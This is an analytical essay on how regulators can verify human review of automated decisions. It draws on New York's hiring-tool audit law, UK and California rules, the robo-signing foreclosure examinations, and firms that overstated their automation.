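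Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues extracted from the published audits were below 0.8. But people who work for audit firms told researchers in a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid to have a covered tool audited and then didn't publish the audit. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although it may have stopped using the tool.

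An employer with a bad result has good reason not to publish it. The fine for one continuous violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.7 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. If employers publish good results and claim an exemption when the results are bad, the public record will show almost no bias, however much there is.

The employer also chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but the city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them. The law requires publication of only the most recent audit, so an employer that dislikes the first result could apparently commission a second audit and publish that instead. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, the rules also largely let the auditor decide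 how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Employers and auditors also have some choice over which data to include. An employer may limit the audit to certain months or regions if the summary discloses this. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, this removed a fifth of the ratios, many of them for indigenous people. Employers that use the same tool may also pool their data. Suppose a firm with 500 applicants has a ratio of 0.5 for women and joins a pool of 50,000 applicants with a ratio of 0.95. The firm can then publish the pool's ratio, which its own applicants will hardly affect.

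An outside audit can still help a firm find out whether its software discriminates, because an auditor can calculate selection rates that an applicant could never obtain. But even if the auditor is completely honest, a bias audit reveals little about whether the software or the recruiter decides, because it compares groups of applicants rather than comparing the software's recommendations with the recruiter's decisions. An auditor who has the scores could easily make that second comparison too, if the law required it.

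### How the city looked for violations

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had mostly waited for complaints, and it received two. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when state auditors tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an article from a consultancy that works in this market.

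Better telephone routing would probably have helped only a little. Under the guidance, complainants are asked to name the tool and its type, which an applicant is unlikely to know if the employer hasn't told her it uses one.

The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had published the results. The department had mostly not used its own formal procedure for such investigations or asked the city's technology office for help.

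The way the department picked the 32 companies seems to me a bigger problem than the 16 or more violations it overlooked. The department took the companies from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, which list employers that had published an audit, so it checked only employers that had already accepted that the law applied to them. It couldn't have found any employer that wrongly claimed to be exempt, however carefully it read the audits.

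The department replied that limited resources had forced it to rely on complaints, and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The point about resources is fair. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, told the City Council that the department isn't an expert on AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. The point about non-compliance is much weaker, because two complaints and a list of volunteers wouldn't produce such evidence even if most employers were breaking the law.

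The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to track complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to take the steps most likely to find employers that had kept silent. Timko and Schmidt report that it would not study why it gets so few complaints, set up a process for finding violations that nobody complains about, or investigate all 17 potential violations.

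The department has changed considerably since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among his priorities. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, he gave a speech shortly before a council hearing on AI in October 2026, outlining a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. It isn't clear how much of this effort has gone into enforcing Local Law 144.

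The City Council has ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. A separate bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office inside the department. The office would run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement but couldn't impose penalties itself, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The portal would be of limited use to applicants who don't know that software ranked them.

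### British employers who thought their recruiters decided

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked employers how they hire, and more than 30 spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, many employers described their tools as support for human decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers who automate parts of their recruitment are likely relying on solely automated decisions.

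These employers probably weren't lying, since a firm that knows it is breaking the rules has little reason to invite the regulator in. Browne Jacobson, another law firm, suspects that many assumed they were covered because a recruiter reviews a shortlist at some point. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter spends a week on the top 50. She may choose very carefully among them, but the other 950 were rejected before she began, without any human involvement. The ICO expects employers who use human review to apply it to all candidates at the same stage.

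The ICO stresses that its findings come from conversations, not an audit or investigation, and it qualifies them with "likely". The employers who volunteered may also be more careful than others. Still, the British regulator looked at how the tools worked in practice and often disagreed with the employer's description, whereas in New York 23 of 26 employers said the law didn't apply and nobody checked. The ICO told some employers to change what they were doing, and 16 companies had acted on its recommendations by the end of March, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

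### When the ban becomes a permission

British law changed while the ICO was finishing this work. After leaving the EU, Britain had kept its own version of Article 22 of the GDPR, which banned solely automated decisions. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations to make such decisions since 5 February 2026 if they provide safeguards and let people challenge the result. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data.

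A decision is still solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved, and the ICO says that token reviews don't count. According to Browne Jacobson's summary, a person must be able to genuinely influence the outcome before the employer applies it, and have the authority and competence to change it. The ICO's more detailed guidance was a draft at that point, open for comment until 29 May 2026, so its wording may have changed.

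An employer now gains much less by pretending that a recruiter decided. Before February, letting software reject applicants was usually illegal, so employers had a reason to disguise it. Suppose an employer rejects 9,500 of 10,000 applicants. A recruiter who spent five minutes on each rejected applicant would need about 790 hours. If the employer instead admits that software rejects them, and 2% ask for a human review, 190 reviews of 15 minutes each take less than 48 hours.

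The drawback is that the limit itself has mostly gone. That may be acceptable to someone who wants accurate information about automation or a way for applicants to contest a rejection, but not to someone who mainly wants people to keep making these decisions. Some employers will also keep insisting that their recruiters decide, because the remaining duties are still a burden and they would rather not have to tell 9,500 people that software rejected them.

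### California's test and the records it calls for

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, has written human involvement into its definition. Its rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. According to the text that the software company Syrenis reproduces, a reviewer counts as involved only if she

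- knows how to interpret and use the output,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If she does all three, the tool falls outside the rules. If not, and the tool is used for a significant decision such as hiring or lending, the business must give people notice and information about the tool and, in many cases, a way to opt out. Businesses that already use such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply. During the consultation, some commenters complained that even a revised definition was too broad, but the agency disagreed (CPPA, *FSOR Appendix B*).

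This is much closer to a definition of real review than New York's. It asks what the reviewer does, not what weight a policy gives her. An employer still applies the test to itself, however, and one that gets it wrong looks from outside like one that gets it right. Lowenstein Sandler (2025), a law firm, advises that oversight has to be "substantive and documented" for a business to benefit from it. An employer that expects to defend its exemption would need different records for each part of the test:

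| Part of the test | Record that would help | Record that proves little |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows how to use the output | Results of a test in which she had to spot wrong rankings | A certificate for watching a training video |
| Reviews the output and other information | A log of the CVs she opened and for how long, with reasons that refer to them | A click on "reject" |
| Has authority to change the decision | Low-ranked applicants she advanced without a manager's approval | A policy that says she may |

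The helpful records take time to accumulate, so an employer that wants to rely on the exception from January 2027 but only starts logging in March will have none for the first two months.

### Four hundred rejections in an hour

Suppose a company with offices in New York, London and San Francisco receives 500 applications for a junior accounting job at each. Software scores and ranks the applicants. At each office, a recruiter rejects 400 of them in an hour, one every nine seconds. She sees each applicant's name, score and current job, can open the CV, and may advance anyone she likes. She has had training on the software. Company policy gives the score a weight of 40% and her judgement 60%.

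| Place | What the company would argue | Probable answer | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City | The recruiter's judgement counts for more than the score | Exempt on paper, covered if the city looks at how she really decides | If covered, a yearly bias audit and notices |
| UK | She has the authority and competence to change any result | A token review, so solely automated | Lawful with safeguards |
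| California | She is trained, has authority and looks at every applicant | Fails the second part, because nobody analyses an application in nine seconds | Notices and the other duties from January 2027 |

New York's definition is in one way the broadest of the three, because it covers software whose score counts for more than any other factor, even if a recruiter spends ten minutes on every CV. In California, that review would probably take the tool outside the rules. But New York's definition is also the easiest to escape in practice, because the company sets the weights and can avoid the law by writing in a policy document that another factor counts for 60%.

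The pattern of rejections would be good evidence against that 60%. If the recruiter in New York rejected exactly the 400 applicants with the lowest scores, that would suggest she followed the ranking, even if the ranking was good. The applicants ranked 95th to 105th have nearly identical scores, and someone who judged them independently would almost certainly prefer the 103rd to the 97th now and then. The city would need only the scores and the outcomes to check for this pattern.

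Her nine seconds are an average, so she may have rejected 360 people with one click because they scored below 60, then spent 90 seconds on each of the other 40. That is a more sensible way to use an hour, and the company could honestly say that she examined the difficult cases. But the 360 rejections would have had no human involvement, and the ICO's demand for consistent treatment within a stage would count against the company.

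### Making employers state their exemption

New York could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring a short declaration from every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants. Employers who consider themselves exempt would name the tool, say why the law doesn't cover it, and state how many applicants they rejected and how many hours recruiters spent on them. The company above would have to report 400 rejections and one hour. Some employers would lie or still file nothing, but an official can disprove a false declaration, and an employer who files nothing would be in breach whether or not its tool needed an audit. Firms whose recruiters do read every CV would have extra paperwork too, though they could complete it within minutes.

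The city can begin without a new law. The state auditors concluded that Local Law 144 allows the department to investigate on its own initiative, though Wright and colleagues thought it had no such power. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can also issue subpoenas. He could pick 50 employers at random from those advertising jobs in the city, whether or not they have published an audit, and ask each for the scores and outcomes of its last 1,000 applicants.

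## Mass-signed foreclosure papers: what examiners find that firms do not report

New York's consumer department has rarely looked inside firms that say their staff make the decisions. Bank regulators do this routinely through supervisory examinations, which they can start without a complaint. In late 2010 they examined 14 American mortgage companies, after news broke that employees were swearing to the contents of thousands of foreclosure papers a month without reading them, a practice the press called "robo-signing". The signatures were nominal sign-off, though no AI was involved, and courts relied on them to take people's homes.

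### Four hundred documents a day

A mortgage servicer collects payments on home loans and forecloses if the borrower stops paying. In 23 states it usually has to go to court, where it can ask the judge to decide without a trial. The servicer then submits an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the facts, instead of calling a witness. Thomas Cox, a retired bank lawyer who defended homeowners in Maine as a volunteer, told a committee of Congress that the affidavit is the only evidence the judge sees if the homeowner doesn't oppose the request (Cox 2010, *Foreclosed Justice*).

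In June 2010 Cox questioned Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for the servicer GMAC Mortgage. According to the transcript, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), outside lawyers drafted each affidavit and filled in the amounts owed. Stephan's team of 14 printed it, stamped his name on it and brought it to him in a folder. He compared the main figures with those on his computer screen, signed, and handed it back for a notary to certify.

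He didn't read the other paragraphs or check whether the exhibits were attached, and he never appeared before the notary. Yet he swore in the affidavit that he had custody of the loan records and that the attached copies were correct. He agreed that he didn't know whether any of it was true apart from the due date and the balances.

Stephan said he handled 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day, and that each affidavit of this kind took him five to ten minutes. At that pace, 400 affidavits would take 33 to 67 hours, while an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each. But the 400 documents included deeds and other simpler papers, so these figures alone don't prove that he rushed the affidavits. His own description of what he skipped is much stronger evidence.

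His pay did not depend on how many documents he signed, and he believed he was following company policy. A colleague had trained him for three days, without written materials. He kept no log of what he signed, although the notaries kept one of what they notarised. So GMAC had designed the job badly, and even a more conscientious employee could hardly have done it properly at 400 documents a day.

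### Why it took so long to surface

According to Cox, a Florida court sanctioned GMAC in 2006 over a similar affidavit, and the company's in-house lawyer told staff to fix the problem, but they ignored him. *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) records another lawyer questioning Stephan in a Florida case six months before Cox did. Stephan later conceded that he may have been signing 10,000 documents a month at that time.

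The practice became a national scandal only in September 2010. Stephan's admission led his employer to halt evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. GMAC called the practice a procedural error. In a statement reproduced in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*, the company said its internal review had found no factual misstatements about matters such as the loan balance or missed payments.

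Cox thought many of the affidavits were false. He estimated that when volunteer and legal aid lawyers in Maine opposed a servicer's request for judgment, the servicer lost more than 75% of the time. These lawyers may have had the stronger cases, and a judge can refuse a request because the paperwork is poor even if the borrower has defaulted. But Cox also estimated that fewer than 6% of the homeowners who needed legal help could get it. At those rates, a servicer that won every uncontested case would still win about 95% overall, so it would have had little financial reason to hire people to read the files.

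The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners on site all year at large servicers, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2014), a report by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress. Yet OCC examiners and their colleagues at other agencies started a joint review of foreclosures only after the allegations came out. Examiners have the power to question the person who signs, but it does little good until they think to use it.

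### What examiners found at 14 servicers

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and two other agencies jointly examined 14 mortgage servicers in the last quarter of 2010 and published their findings in April 2011. These servicers handled more than two thirds of American mortgages. Examiners studied the servicers' procedures and self-assessments, interviewed the people who prepared, signed and notarised documents, and reviewed roughly 2,800 foreclosure files.

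| What examiners looked at | What they concluded |
| --- | --- |
| Interviews and the servicers' self-assessments | Signers often hadn't checked the documents or didn't know the facts they swore to |
| Amounts in affidavits, compared with the servicers' records | Some servicers had errors, typically under $500, and nearly half of these hurt the borrower |
| Loan documents and borrowers' files | Borrowers were seriously behind, and servicers generally had the right to foreclose |
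| Internal audits and quality control | Weak at all 14 servicers, and the few audits had missed the basic problems |

To learn who had read the files, examiners had to ask the signers. The files would have shown very little, because a robo-signed affidavit has the same signature and notary's stamp as an honest one. For most servicers, examiners couldn't even find a clear trail from the amounts in the affidavit to the company's records. Servicers also admitted some of the problems in their self-assessments, but they wrote those after the scandal broke, knowing that examiners were coming.

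The findings on accuracy partly support GMAC's defence. Most of these borrowers had stopped paying, so a careful signer would usually have reached the same result as a careless one. But examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should have stopped, and a signer who had opened the file might well have noticed why. Some borrowers had legal protection as members of the armed forces, some had just filed for bankruptcy, and others qualified for a trial period of reduced payments or were already in one.

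The 2,800 files weren't a random sample, so examiners couldn't say how many such cases there were in the country. They had chosen many files because of complaints or because an area had a lot of foreclosures, and picked the rest by judgement. They also didn't go through each borrower's full payment history, so they could have missed payments that a servicer had credited to the wrong account two years earlier. A file also couldn't show that an employee had told a borrower on the phone to fall behind in order to qualify for help.

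### Two billion dollars to find out who was harmed

The agencies ordered all 14 servicers to improve their staffing, training and controls. Each also had to hire an independent consultant to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and find the borrowers it had harmed. The Federal Reserve later issued similar orders to two more companies. About 4.4 million borrowers were eligible for review, and by December 2012 the consultants planned to review more than 800,000 loans, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013).

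By the end of 2012, the consultants for the servicers that settled first had completed about 14% of the files they were supposed to review. The work had cost $1.7 billion by August of that year, and the consultants expected to need at least $2 billion more. About 6.5% of the completed files showed financial harm, and the OCC used this to estimate that borrowers would eventually receive about $1.2 billion. The servicers would therefore have spent roughly three dollars on consultants for every dollar of compensation.

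From January 2013, regulators let 15 of the 16 companies stop the reviews and pay borrowers instead. They paid $3.9 billion to the 4.4 million borrowers, an average of about $890 each. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000, depending mostly on facts the servicer could look up, such as whether the borrower was in the armed forces. GAO considered the total reasonable, but a borrower who lost her home through an error that didn't fit a category could get a few hundred dollars, as could someone whose foreclosure was entirely correct.

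The companies also promised $6 billion of help to prevent further foreclosures. Most of those GAO interviewed expected to reach their share without increasing the help they were already giving, so this part of the deal may have changed very little.

GAO blamed the failed review partly on the regulators, who gave the consultants broad guidance, kept revising it, and didn't compare the consultants' methods. Among the first servicers to settle, the share of completed files with financial harm ranged from zero to more than a quarter in some categories. Nobody could tell whether this variation came from differences between the servicers or between the consultants.

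The review was also expensive because reviewers were trying to reconstruct, years later, decisions that nobody had documented properly. Even spread over all 800,000 loans, $1.7 billion is more than $2,000 per loan, and most of those reviews were unfinished. Cox, by comparison, had questioned Stephan for 95 minutes, including breaks. An interview can establish that a company's signers don't read what they sign, but it can't identify which borrowers lost money as a result. A regulator that only wants to enforce a cap on AI decisions needs just the first finding, which costs less to obtain.

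### A monitor with error thresholds

In February 2012 the five largest servicers settled with the federal government and 49 states. They agreed to provide about $25 billion in relief and to follow detailed standards, which included basing affidavits on the signer's own review of the records. An independent monitor, Joseph Smith, checked their compliance.

In *Original Servicers' Final Compliance Update*, Smith (2016) describes how each servicer's internal review group tested samples of loans against up to 33 measures. Accountants working for Smith then retested part of each sample. A servicer failed if its error rate exceeded 1% for wrongful foreclosure sales, 5% for preparing affidavits and most other measures, or 10% for some deadlines.

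The groups generally aimed for 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, assuming that 5% of files had errors. The standard formula gives the number of files this takes:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

This number barely depends on how many loans the servicer has, provided it has many thousands. A servicer with a true error rate of 6% would still pass a 5% test by chance about one time in six, and one with a rate of 4% would fail almost as often. Repeating the tests every quarter reduces this problem.

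A servicer that failed a measure first had to correct the cause and, if the problem was widespread, compensate the borrowers it had materially harmed. It could face a penalty only if it failed the same measure again in one of the next two quarters. The maximum was $1 million, or $5 million for repeatedly failing particular measures, both small amounts for a bank the size of JPMorgan Chase.

At first the results looked better than borrowers' experience. In Smith's first report, four of the five banks failed at least one measure but none failed more than three, according to the Center for Responsible Lending's *Analysis of Recent Reports from the Monitor of the National Mortgage Settlement* (2013). HuffPost (2013) noted that state attorneys general and housing advocates were meanwhile reporting pervasive violations. Both accounts could be accurate, because a servicer can pass every test and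 still mistreat people in ways no test covers. Smith (2013) used complaints and his own results to negotiate four more measures, on billing, changes to loans and the employees assigned to borrowers.

By the third quarter of 2015, the servicers covered by his final report passed everything he tested. That quarter, 176 professionals spent about 21,000 hours on 156 tests at five companies, or about 135 hours per test. Even so, the testing was far cheaper than the abandoned file review, and it produced results every few months.

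The method had a serious weakness because the servicers' own employees did the first round of testing. Ocwen, which had bought part of GMAC's mortgage business out of bankruptcy, got good marks for the second half of 2013. According to American Banker's *Ocwen Loan Reviews Faulted by Monitor After Whistleblower Report*, these marks were based on internal reporting that an outside auditor had reviewed. In May 2014 an employee contacted Smith and questioned the internal testing group's independence. National Mortgage News' *Ocwen fails loan mod compliance test in mortgage settlement* reports that the employee claimed Ocwen was choosing the loan files itself instead of taking a statistical sample.

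Smith brought in forensic accountants and trial lawyers to interview staff and read documents, and set up a hotline for other employees. An accounting firm then redid the tests with 27 people, according to the Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight's *Ocwen Second Interim Update*. The firm found that Ocwen had failed a test on documents for loan changes that it had reported passing. Ocwen passed eight other tests. Its internal group got a new head and was formally separated from management, and Smith (2015) told the court he now had "a measure of assurance" about the group's independence.

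Most of the results that Smith's accountants redid were acceptable, but he couldn't have known that without the retest. The outside auditor missed the problem with the samples, which came to light only because an employee reported it. A regulator that draws the sample itself relies less on such tips.

One useful measure for a cap on AI decisions would be the share of refusals in which the reviewer's reason matches the documents in the file. Testing 456 of the hypothetical lender's refusals at ten minutes each would take 76 hours, or about two weeks for one examiner. Like Smith's measure, however, it would not show whether a person had done the review. An affidavit can contain the right amount even if nobody checked it, and a reason can match the file because software wrote it.

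### Questioning the people who approve AI decisions

An examiner can choose the files herself and question the clerk who approved them, whereas an applicant sees only her own letter and an auditor depends on what the client lets him see. Suppose she picks ten of this morning's refusals at the lender and asks one of the three clerks which documents he opened, what worried him about each application and when he last disagreed with the software. If he can't answer, she has good evidence within an hour that he was only signing off. He may not remember the details after 1,700 files, but that would also be evidence about the workload.

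She can then check his answers against the log and ask his manager for the staffing plan. A plan that allows 17 seconds per file is better evidence than any single interview, because it shows that the lender never expected a review. Clerks may be more honest with an examiner than with an auditor their employer pays, though some will worry about their jobs either way.

American supervisors have so far published more about lenders' models than about the people who approve the results. In January 2025 the CFPB described examinations of lenders that used credit-scoring models, some with more than 1,000 input variables. At credit card lenders, examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. Using publicly available software, they identified alternative models that reduced the gap and predicted about as well. Rejected applicants could not have done this because they lack access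 to the model and to other people's data. The bureau also told lenders to test whether the reasons in their refusal notices were accurate.

In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director ordered staff to stop examinations. An internal memo in April called for half as many examinations as before, with a focus on the largest banks, and told staff not to pursue discrimination on statistical evidence alone, the kind of evidence behind the January findings.

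The Federal Reserve and the OCC focused on risk to the bank itself. In guidance issued the same month as the 2011 foreclosure orders, they asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have independent people validate them, and track how often staff overrode the results. They treated a high override rate as a sign that a model might need revision. That is sensible for finding bad models, but it doesn't flag an office that never overrides anything. An examiner concerned with nominal sign-off could use the same records and start with the lowest override rates.

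Insurance regulators have come closer to asking about the human role in decisions. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates US state insurance regulators, issued a model bulletin. It advises insurers to match their controls to the risk of harm to consumers, and one factor is how far humans are involved in the final decision. The association has since developed a questionnaire for examiners about where an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, which systems are high-risk and what data they use. Twelve states set out to pilot it in 2026.

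Such a questionnaire saves examiners time, but the answers are still self-reports. If an insurer writes that a doctor makes every final decision, the examiner needs each doctor's denials and hours to check this, as an examiner would have needed them at Cigna.

British supervisors have the same difficulty. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey published in November 2024, financial firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% involved fully autonomous decisions. Nearly half the firms also said they only partly understood the AI they used. The 2% may be accurate, since many of these tools do minor office work. But the firms classified themselves, and many employers in the ICO's recruitment study seem to have classified themselves wrongly. The two authorities could check the figure by visiting a few dozen of the firms that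 reported "partly automated" and watching someone use the tool.

### Human work sold as AI

Firms also sometimes overstate their automation. Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice assistant that took drive-through orders. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that the assistant eliminated the need for human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders required human help. For a time, Presto had also used another company's technology without disclosing it.

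Presto had disclosed part of the truth earlier. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that, according to the company's filings, workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. Presto settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no fine, partly because its finances were poor and it had cooperated.

Nate, a shopping app, is a more extreme case. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases on other companies' websites and that people stepped in only when it failed. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud and the SEC sued him. They alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. The Information had reported in 2022 that people handled a large share of the purchases. According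 to the indictment, Nate tracked its automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to the figures and told employees they were a trade secret.

These are allegations, but they suggest where a regulator should look. A company that automates decisions usually needs to know how many still require paid labour, because this determines its costs. The number may be on a manager's dashboard even if the company has never disclosed it. An examiner can ask to see this number, which an applicant wouldn't know exists.

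Firms tend to report whatever benefits them. A start-up seeking investment has a reason to exaggerate its automation, and a lender under a cap has a reason to understate it. A lender in both positions may tell investors that AI decides 95% of its applications while telling the regulator that a clerk decides every one. The two statements are easy to compare. Both could be technically true if the lender uses "decides" in different senses, but it would then have to explain which sense applies under the law. Uber's privacy statement, which described its account closures as automated, hurt it in Amsterdam in much the same way.

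### Few examiners and secret findings

One drawback of examinations, which better questions wouldn't fix, is that the public rarely learns the results. The agencies that reviewed foreclosures normally keep findings about individual firms confidential, and named the 14 servicers only because they were also taking formal action against them. The CFPB's January 2025 report named no lenders. Confidentiality can make banks more willing to show examiners their problems, but it means a customer whose bank failed an examination usually can't use that in a complaint. Outsiders also can't judge whether the examiners did a good job. Publishing anonymous figures, such as the review time at each lender, would make that easier to judge without identifying anyone.

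Examiners can also limit themselves to checking paperwork. GAO found that regulators reviewing the help servicers had promised to struggling borrowers verified the servicers' policies without testing whether staff followed them. The temptation to do this is stronger with AI because a policy on human oversight is easier to read than a scoring model. A regulator without data scientists may never examine anything beyond the policy. The CFPB's work shows that a team with the right skills can test a model using free software, but also that a single memo can remove the team's mandate.

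A change of government can weaken any regulator, and examinations are especially vulnerable because officials must choose to carry them out. A driver or a patient can still sue under a law the regulator has stopped enforcing, if the law gives them that right. But Cox's estimates from Maine suggest that few people would have a lawyer.

The shortage of examiners matters less if they don't try to review everything. Stephan's employer or any regulator could have learned what was wrong by asking him. An agency with ten examiners could spend a morning at each of several hundred lenders a year, talking to the employees whose names appear on the most approvals. It could then save the 456-file tests for lenders where those employees can't explain what they signed.
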